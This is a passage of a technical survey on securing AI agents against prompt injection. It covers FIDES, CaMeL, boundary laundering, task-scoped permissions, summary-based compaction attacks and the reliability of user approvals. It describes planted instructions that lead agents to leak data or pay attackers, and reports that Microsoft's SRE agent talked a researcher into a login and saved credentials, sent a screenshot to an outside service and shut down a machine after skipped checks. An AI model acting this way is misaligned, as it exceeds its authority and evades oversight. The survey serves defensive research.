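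Browsers with built-in agents have brought back close equivalents of both, according to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026. In one test, the user asked for a summary, and planted text led the agent to open another service where the user was logged in, find the user's name and send it to the attacker. In another, a direct message on Instagram led the agent to leak contact names or parts of other messages. The same-origin policy does not stop these attacks because the request comes from the agent, which can use the user's logins on every site.

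Trail of Bits does not name the browsers, whose makers declined coordinated disclosure, and gives no success rates. Its tests show that the problem affects products other than ChatGPT, but readers cannot use them to compare products.

The firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the sites and files whose content has entered the agent's context. While the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. Once the list contains one site, the agent may contact only that site. Once it contains two or more, the agent may not make any requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

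A browser could enforce this rule without judging any text, but the rule would severely limit what the agent can do. An agent that has opened one shop to check the price of a kettle could not open a second shop to compare. As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins. The agent could then visit both shops but could not use the user's account at either, and the firm concedes that this removes much of the convenience people want from a browser with an agent.

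### A fresh context for each tool

An operating system gives each process its own memory, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is to give each tool its own context. Pirch and colleagues suggest that each tool call should receive only the data it needs, through defined inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues sketch how this could work in ChatGPT:

1. The main conversation belongs to the user and the platform, and apps cannot write to it directly.
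2. When the user asks for a hotel, the main model summarises the relevant part of the conversation and starts a new context for the hotel app with that summary.
3. Anything the hotel app writes for the model stays in the new context.
4. When the app has a result, the main model inspects it before adding it to the conversation.

The sightseeing app would also have its own context, so it could no longer leave an instruction where the hotel search would find it. But it still has to return its list of viewpoints, and an instruction could come back with the list. An Android phone's kernel can check who is sending a message to whom and pass on the contents without acting on them. The main model has to read the contents to check them, and an instruction can take effect when the model reads it. Wang and colleagues therefore call the return path "fundamentally porous".

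Tool descriptions also need to be kept separate, because the model reads them before it calls any tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* proposes Tool-Guard, a defence that isolates tools from one another while the model plans. Tool-Guard cut successful attacks to a negligible level, and the agent typically chose the same action as it would have if it had seen all the tools together.

The simplest way to give an agent a fresh context is for the runtime to clear the old one whenever the user assigns a new task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but less useful, because the agent forgets what it has already learned.

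### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control handles the return path by having the runtime label data according to where it came from and who may see it. The labels restrict what the agent can do next, so nobody has to decide whether a particular message is harmful.

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, uses two labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data. If the runtime combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. If it combines data *x* and *y* into a new piece *z*, only people who may read both may read the result:

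R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

R stands for the set of permitted readers. The runtime then applies rules to each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its details come from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only to that data's permitted readers.

Labels alone would make most agents much less useful. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the runtime has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, because the runtime has no way to track which words influenced the output. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks without the rules and 20% with them.

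### A planner that does not read the mail

An agent keeps more of the isolation between its tools if the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, in which a planner model reads the user's request and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes Python code from the user's request before it has seen any tool results. An interpreter runs the code, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules at every tool call. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one.

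FIDES is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and the runtime hides a result only if showing it would further restrict the agent. The planner can retrieve hidden text, but the runtime then treats the planner's decisions as untrusted.

One task that Costa and colleagues work through is to read the latest mail and create a calendar event if someone has proposed a meeting. With the stranger's request for a bank statement also in the mailbox, the task would run like this:

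1. The runtime marks the user's request as trusted. The planner reads it and writes a call to fetch the mail.
2. The runtime stores the text of the messages in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner never sees the line about the bank statement.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the messages contain a proposal for a meeting. The runtime forces the answer to be either yes or no.
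4. The planner looks at the answer, which is yes. The answer comes from untrusted mail, so the rules must make an exception for it, on the grounds that an attacker can do little with one bit.
5. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The runtime stores these in another variable.
6. The planner writes a call to create an event from that variable. The runtime checks the labels, fills in Thursday at ten and makes the call.

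The stranger's instruction reaches only a model without tools, so it does not trigger a search for the statement. The meeting still gets into the calendar, though the stricter permission rule for Android apps would have prevented that.

A stranger could still mislead the quarantined model about the meeting. For example, the model might add the stranger as a guest and copy the colleague's message into the event's description. The rule about readers would stop this invitation because the colleague's message has the readers {user, colleague} and the stranger's has {user, stranger}, so only the user may read something derived from both. The same rule would also stop an invitation to the colleague, but the planner could avoid this by asking about each message separately. The checks would probably allow a false appointment that affected only the user's own calendar.

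Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need them. The steps above therefore illustrate the design and are not a test result.

A later proposal, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), applies the rules separately to each field of a tool call. For example, a coding agent can take the name of the file to repair from an error log, but the log's contents cannot determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change is marked as approved. Across 400 test episodes, the agent completed 231 tasks safely and no unauthorised action got past the checks.

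### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Many products now divide work among several agents, with a coordinator that calls the others as tools. Each agent has its own context, much as in the proposal for ChatGPT. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL.

The researchers asked a coordinator agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, the coordinator had them summarised, and a notification agent was to send the message. An instruction they had planted in the database did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, because their planners never read it. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then sent the applicants'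 details to an outside address as well as to Julie.

The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any such system with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for the coordinator's instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner cannot read what the data channel carries.

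This partly answers the objection that the return path can't be made secure. Wang and colleagues assume that the main model has to read a result before passing it on, and conclude that no known technique removes the remaining risk. A planner that handles the result only as a variable doesn't have to read it. Their conclusion is therefore too strong for tasks that can be done this way, though it still applies when the planner has to read the text to decide what to do.

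### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues published the most recent figures in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo for multi-agent systems and ran 949 attacks for each model and each level of protection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
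| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was boundary laundering. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may reflect limited ability more than resistance to attacks, since the model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and an attack also requires it to complete a task.

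On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is incomplete, but CaMeL can only follow a branch already in its program.

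AgentDojo is probably too easy to measure what CaMeL adds to a strong model like GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, and no attack succeeded without it, so these results show no benefit from using it. But AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against every leading model.

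Full protection is also likely to reduce task completion more than these figures suggest. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

FIDES had a similar problem with the models of 2025. With GPT-4o, it completed between 41% and 59% of tasks in the four parts of AgentDojo, while an unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99%. A stronger model, o1, used the hidden variables better and raised the result for travel tasks from 41% to 68%, which agrees with the later finding that capable models lose less performance. Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks with FIDES's rules on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. With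 the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded, mainly because the planner could still choose to look at untrusted text.

A guarantee also depends on the labels being complete. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL that arises when a program changes a public value only if a secret condition is false. If the condition is true, the program skips the change and the interpreter leaves the value marked as public, so anyone who sees the unchanged value can infer the secret. CaMeL also leaks information when it retries after a failure, because each blocked attempt can reveal a little more.

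Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a language in which every value carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that the language's rules prevent such leaks, apart from what someone could learn from a program that never finishes. They also let the programmer decide when to copy or clear a conversation, instead of fixing the division between two models in advance. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. These results are promising but cover just one part of the benchmark.

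### Combining data is the point of an agent

Wang and colleagues accept the argument that shared context is what makes an agent worth having. A ChatGPT user can ask the model to compare the prices in a hotel app with the points in a rewards app, and the model can answer because it has access to both. On a phone, the user would have to open each app and make the comparison by hand.

However, an agent can combine data from two apps without letting either app's data determine its next action. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand, and their percentages correspond to 26 tasks in which the agent only has to move data between tools. In another 51, a model has to read the data, perhaps to summarise it, but the data doesn't affect which tools the agent uses. A two-model design could in principle complete all 77. The hotel comparison should be possible too, because the quarantined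 model can read both sets of figures and write the answer.

In the remaining 20 tasks, the agent's next action depends on what it reads. These include only four of the 60 office and travel tasks but 16 of the 37 banking and Slack tasks. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill, and the agent has to get the amount and recipient from a file. FIDES deliberately blocks many such tasks, since a forged bill can look just like a real one. AgentDojo's designers chose these tasks, so the proportions don't show how often people make such requests in practice.

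Strict separation can also be unnecessary. Many of the travel tasks use tools that the rules allow even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. An ordinary agent with the rules enforced completed 73% of them, compared with 41% for FIDES, because GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden variables. An agent that reads hotel reviews and only reports back to the user has little need for a second model.

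For tasks that do depend on untrusted text, the user can decide whether to trust it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Under FIDES, the user might have to approve ten separate actions. The paper's agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to vouch for the email once and then carry out the whole list. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and it completed up to 9% more tasks when no human was available.

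Vouching for an email to an agent is rather like using the share dialog on a phone. Someone who shares a photo can see what is in it, but a user who vouches for a long email has to notice any item an attacker has added to a list in it, because the agent will treat that item as the user's own request.

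## Whether an agent's authority can be limited to one task

If a user vouches for an email with a false item in its to-do list, the user is safer if the agent has no permission to carry out that item. An agent that can only book meetings cannot pay an invoice, whoever asks it to. Permissions restrict phone apps this way, but nobody can choose an agent's permissions in advance, because the ones it needs depend on the task the user gives it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent that can send money. If its permissions are fixed, the agent either keeps that permission while it summarises the inbox, where a planted instruction could make it send money to a thief, or never has it and cannot refund a friend. The alternative is to give the agent the permissions it needs for one task and withdraw them afterwards.

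### Two requests about one GitLab issue

Christodorescu and colleagues give a small example using GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track bugs. Each bug has a numbered page called an issue. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 that "we are working on it", and then to summarise the same issue. The researchers list the rights for the first request, and those for the second can be worked out in the same way.

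| Request | Rights the agent needs | Rights it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on issue 7745 | Open the issue and write in its comment box | Anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session |
| Summarise issue 7745 | Open the issue | Writing comments, and everything excluded above |

The second request seems to need less authority, since the agent can give up the right to comment. But if issue 7745 refers to another issue, the agent also needs the right to read that one, which the user never mentioned. An attacker could plant a false reference on the same page.

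A person or program therefore has to work out the rights for the new task while untrusted text is in the context, unless the runtime clears the context first. Keeping the rights from the first task doesn't work well. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested this with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a policy from the user's request and ordinary code enforces it. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 two-task sessions when the first policy stayed in force, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

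Another option is to add each new policy to the earlier ones. The agent could then keep working, but its rights would grow throughout the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough for a program to calculate how each addition changes the agent's overall rights.

### Clicks, tool calls and web requests

A policy also needs a place where it can be enforced. Many browser agents work by clicking and typing, and *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains why restricting their clicks fails. A rule that allows a click at the point (246, 1023) might permit "Reply" on one page and "Delete" on the next, and the button at that point can also change with the size of the window. Blocking the command that opens a given site fails too. In a preliminary experiment, an agent that could not open Hacker News directly searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked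 on the result.

Tool calls are easier to restrict if each tool does one thing. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, and a rule can check both. Tiffany and colleagues point out that such checks stop working with a tool that runs any Python program the model writes, because they would have to determine what the program does.

Meng and colleagues instead check the requests that the browser sends to websites. When someone adds a login key to a GitLab account, the browser sends the same kind of request to the same address however the person reached the button. Their system, ceLLMate, relies on each site to publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches such requests to actions like "view cart" or "place order". The site's developers or another trusted party also write a set of policies for these actions. A language model selects the policies needed for the user's task,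 and once the user confirms them, a browser extension blocks any request they don't allow.

For a GitLab task almost identical to the one above, the model selected the rights to read and write issues, which appear to be broader than the rights in the table because they are not limited to one issue. The researchers then ran 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent, for example by deleting a project or creating an access token for the attacker. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Each attack needed an action outside the selected policies, so the test shows that the enforcement works but not how much an attacker could do with the permitted actions. The browsing test took 7% to 15% longer with ceLLMate.

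Current models can choose policies from a prepared list fairly easily. Three models selected exactly the right policies in at least 94% of tasks for each type of website. They were less reliable when a shopping task also required them to fill in a value such as a price limit, getting everything right in 26 to 31 of 32 such tasks.

The sitemap is ceLLMate's weak point. If it omits an action, the agent is no better protected than before. ceLLMate also does not yet check WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates. It relies on site owners to cooperate, yet the paper's main example is Amazon, which has gone to court to keep agents out of its store. Companies could write sitemaps for the sites their employees use, but they would have to update them whenever those sites changed.

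Restrictions are hardest for an agent to bypass when the operating system enforces them, but an ordinary kernel has no information about GitLab issues. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of operating system to address this. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest that lists the sites, files, tools and outputs its task requires. The system builds an interface with only those functions, so an agent that has not declared network access has no function for using the network. The design assumes that the manifest comes from a trusted source. The kernel cannot work out what a request about issue 7745 requires, so someone must still do that.

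### Lists of permitted tools and skills

The simplest policy for a single task is a list of tools the agent may use. In the bank statement example, a list without the tool for sending mail would have the same gap as a read-only mail token. The agent could still invite the stranger to an event, because a plain list doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes to the tools it may use.

Skills are more like apps than agents are. A developer writes a skill for a stated purpose, so a reviewer can compare that purpose with what the skill does. However, one skill may cover many tasks and need different rights for each. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore generates tasks that a skill could serve and, for each one, looks for actions the task does not require.

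Models do not reliably choose the narrower tool or skill on their own. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often took more privilege than they needed. They made more errors when requests were incomplete or loosely defined, as ordinary requests tend to be.

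Companies often give an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might need, rather than only those needed for one task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a classifier could predict the permissions a task needs from its description. Noyan used 600 tasks at a fictional company with 15 permissions and kept 100 of them for the test. A small model trained for this purpose denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only a few examples, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 42%.

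Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings. The security benefit was still large. Role-based limits removed 28% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with every permission would have, and adding the trained classifier raised this to 84%. The 84% somewhat overstates the classifier's benefit, because it counts wrongly denied permissions as a gain.

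### Policies written from the request

Sapien, a prototype from Google, generates a more detailed policy. Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A policy that only listed the allowed tools would have to permit payments of any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, then allow a payment only to someone listed as having sent money in the past week, and only for the amount that person sent. The model that writes this policy reads the request and the tools' documentation but none of the user's mail or files, so text an attacker plants there cannot influence what it writes. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy and the results of earlier calls.

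Some requests leave the details to a document, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". Sapien first allows only the call that fetches the list, then writes the rest of the policy after the list arrives. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore gain whatever rights the false items require. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to delegate to the list, much as Prudentia's user does by vouching for an email.

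In their security test, they assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and they looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The results therefore did not depend on whether a model fell for an attack. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with 32 applications. The AgentDojo figures in the table are ranges across four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

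| Policy | AgentDojo tasks lost, out of 97 | AgentDojo attacks ruled out | Toolathlon attacks ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| List of tools for each task | 0–2 | 83–87% | 32% |
| Sapien | 1–5 | 93–95% | 65% |

The list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there require a tool that the user's task does not. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task did require, as a competent attacker would. A third of those attacks remained possible even with Sapien.

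The tasks that Sapien lost usually failed because the policy's author had to guess what the data looked like. In one case the policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Sapien is also slow, averaging 66 to 144 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Writing the policy took most of the time, and this delay matters less when the task itself takes ten minutes.

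In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) compared model-generated policies from Progent with handwritten policies in their own system, also called AgentCap. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and AgentCap completed 78%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls that used others. AgentCap cut the rate of successful attacks from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o, and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each part of the benchmark after reading the descriptions of that part's tasks. Progent generated each policy from a single request, which is closer to how an assistant for the general public would have to work.

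Nobody can yet prove that a policy generated from a user's request matches that request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open research problem because, although a program can enforce a formal policy exactly, the request is in ordinary language and may use words like "sensitive" that have no fixed definition. For a broad request such as "handle my inbox", even a policy that matches has to permit nearly everything.

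### When a summary replaces the request

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long conversation the runtime has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the runtime inserted the summary as a message from the user. A system like Progent determines the user's request from the latest user message, so it may mistake the summary for that request.

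In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent refuses the payment because answering the question does not require one. When the agent's history is later compacted into a summary, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent writes a new policy from the summary, and this policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account. When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

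Stronger models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but they rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and a forged notice gave a different one. Policies written from the summary allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies written from the user's own words never allowed it.

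A better summary would not solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a policy allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged record. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that has only the text to go on,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the forged notice looks exactly like the landlord's, the distance is 0 and the system pays both accounts equally often.

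The proposed remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different texts. The runtime attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when the user sends it. The policy writer receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order, while the agent reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 test episodes with this setup. It protects anything the user has said, such as the landlord's account number. If the user only says "pay the rent to the account in the notice", the inequality still applies, and the system can do better only by verifying who sent the notice.

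### Tokens for accounts on other computers

The mail, money and company servers an agent works with are mostly on computers outside the user's sandbox. Services there accept any request with a valid token, so a limit to one task has to be in the token or in the services' own rules.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much it helps to limit an agent's token to the actions and resources of its task. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In one kind of scenario, the user asks for a summary of a file and planted text tells the agent to delete it. Each time a model chose an action, Hagverdiyev sent the same request to the service with a broad token and again with the narrow one. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their task. With the broad token, 1,649 of them went through and did harm, while the narrow token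 stopped them all and blocked no legitimate requests.

This result is very clear, but Hagverdiyev had written the correct rights for each scenario by hand. The experiment therefore shows what a narrow token can do once someone knows what the task needs, which Noyan's classifiers often got wrong. A token tied to a secret key is useless to anyone who steals only the token, but it did no better in this test because the attacker misused the agent without stealing anything.

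AgentCap issues a new token for each tool call. Its example policy for payments allows one call within 30 seconds, only after the agent has checked the balance, and only to a recipient whose name or account appears in a source the policy's author trusts. An agent can pass some of its authority to a helper, but the helper's token must cover the same action and the same resource, and must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

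where b is the number of calls left, e the time of expiry and d the number of times the holder may pass the authority on. The values with a prime belong to the helper. Because d falls at every step, the chain has to end, and no helper can have more authority than the agent that appointed it.

Services also need to distinguish a user's requests from those of an agent acting for the user. If both use the same login, the service cannot apply a stricter rule to the agent, and its log will show only the user's name. According to Microsoft, customers of Amazon's cloud service can write access rules that distinguish requests sent through Amazon's own MCP server from direct ones. A company could then let an engineer delete a database but refuse the same request from the engineer's agent, provided that the agent can reach the database only through that server.

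Spending limits are appealing because they cap the possible loss. In ceLLMate's example, the agent may check out at Amazon only if the total is at most $50. Meng and colleagues note that a misled agent could get around this by buying two carts at $49 each, so the rule also has to limit the number of purchases. The browser extension must also read the current total, because an agent that changes the quantity and immediately places the order might be checked against the old total. AgentCap's example policy, by contrast, limits the number of payments and checks the recipient but sets no maximum amount.

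Designers can give agents more freedom to take actions that are easy to undo. A mail service might let an agent write drafts freely but not send them. But undoing an action does not always undo its effects. A user can delete a comment on issue 7745, but GitLab may already have emailed it to everyone who follows the issue.

### Microsoft's agent for cloud services

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in a company's cloud services. In August 2026, after the agent had been in production for a year, Microsoft described four failures, none involving an attacker, that had led it to redesign the agent.

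- The agent's access to GitHub expired during a test. It read the runtime's source code, worked out the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later.
- It needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it.
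- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which this had been safe.

Microsoft moved the agent's tools and the code it writes into a small virtual machine that cannot connect to the outside by default. Programs there get placeholders instead of real credentials, as with the option in Claude Code, but each of Microsoft's placeholders works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A placeholder for pushing code to one branch of one project does not work for another project. These placeholders would have prevented the first failure, and blocking outside connections would have prevented the second. For the third, Microsoft is still testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before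 the model reads them.

The agent normally acts under its own identity, which has read-only access until the customer grants it more. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the product's documentation, if that identity lacks the right to run a command, an administrator can let the agent retry it with the administrator's credentials. The result then includes the name of the administrator who granted them. If the administrator also lacks the right, the command fails.

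Sharing one agent among a team creates another case of Hardy's confused deputy risk. An employee who may only view a server could ask the agent to restart it, or teach the agent a behavior that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore sets the available tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking, before the model starts. The agent's environment may reduce that person's authority, but the agent may never extend it.

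These measures do not prevent the fourth failure, which Microsoft sums up as "Right authority, wrong action". The agent was allowed to shut down that machine, so even a single-use token limited to that machine would have let it do so. The product blocks all delete commands, but that block does not cover shutdowns. Microsoft says changes in production currently wait for a person's approval, although the documentation also offers customers an autonomous mode. Microsoft is building a separate check that considers the operation, the target and whether the evidence for acting is current, and describes this as the least settled part of the design.

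The account is unusually frank for a vendor, but it doesn't include figures on how often the new controls stop harmful actions or hinder useful ones. Microsoft also says it recently closed two gaps. The agent could reach a blocked action through a different tool, and an MCP server could expand what its tools did after the customer had approved it.

### What a valid token still permits

Even if GitLab issued a token for a single comment on issue 7745, valid for 30 seconds, a misled agent could use it to post a password it had read elsewhere, or a link to a malicious download, under the user's name. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate does not examine what a permitted comment contains. A rule could require the exact words "we are working on it", because the user supplied them, but it could not do so if the user had asked the agent to answer the questions in the issue.

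*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, had the same difficulty in its AgentDojo tests. In the banking tasks, attackers could not get the agent to pay a new account, but they did divert payments to the user's other existing payees. In another test, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy did not forbid this.

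Most of the attacks Sapien failed to rule out were also of this kind. In 84% of the remaining Toolathlon cases, the harm depended on the meaning of a text, usually one the agent was supposed to write. Information-flow control could keep some of these texts from people who should not see them, but it could not make the texts accurate. One attacker's goal was to turn the rejection of a job candidate into a strong recommendation to hire. To do this, the agent needs only permission to write the interview summary, which the user gave it. Someone would have to read the interviewers' feedback to notice that the summary was false.

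## Whether the user's approval can remain the final check

Many agents ask the user when neither a token nor a rule can show whether the user wanted an action. When a phone app requests the camera, a tap on "Allow" is fairly good evidence that the owner agreed, because the operating system displays the dialog and names the resource, and the tap normally comes from a finger on the screen.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test for whether an agent's approval step deserves the same confidence. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that then runs.

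### What an approval proves when an agent is involved

An agent that operates a phone through simulated touches may be able to press "Allow" as easily as any other button. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked might do this, because it can treat a permission dialog as one more obstacle to finishing the task. Agents that work through text have a similar weakness, because anyone who can write in the chat can answer the agent's questions. Kodathala and colleagues describe a staged attack in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

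One-time login codes no longer show that a person is present either. A service usually texts a code, which the user types in or an app on the phone reads automatically. *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers* (Lei, Nan and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proves only control of a phone number. An agent that can read the user's messages has that control too. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that Google's documentation warns of Gemini reading such codes on a Mac. A listing on Product Hunt advertises a service that delivers text-message codes to agents so that they can get past login screens. An agent that also has the password can complete both steps of a two-factor login without the user.

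Even when a person approves an action, the description they saw may be false. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A hijacked agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves the copy out of an otherwise accurate description. Kodathala and colleagues showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved. When a separate program wrote the approval card from the actual tool call, both addresses appeared and all 15 models refused.

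Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained a placeholder where the report should have been. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often a person would catch an attack. But a person who sees only the description can't notice a recipient it leaves out.

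The action can also change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and could measure this in eight. In four of those eight, another program or a stored record could alter what ran.

### How people answer

Permission prompts had a poor record even before AI agents. Studies of Android's early permission lists found that people paid little attention to the lists and understood little of what they read.

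Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest figures for agents. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with roughly 93% in the company's earlier count. Most requests are routine, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which shows that they do refuse when they have a reason to engage. Some of those rejections were probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety.

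Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

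Developers say they are more attentive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. It found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

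Besides inattention, automatic approval and uninformative prompts can also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

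People without a software background do better when the approval request is in ordinary words. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had not already allowed. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, then approved or denied the actions their rules left open. The table shows how often people approved each of the seven actions when asked.

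| Action nobody had requested | Asked about every action | Model screened first | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
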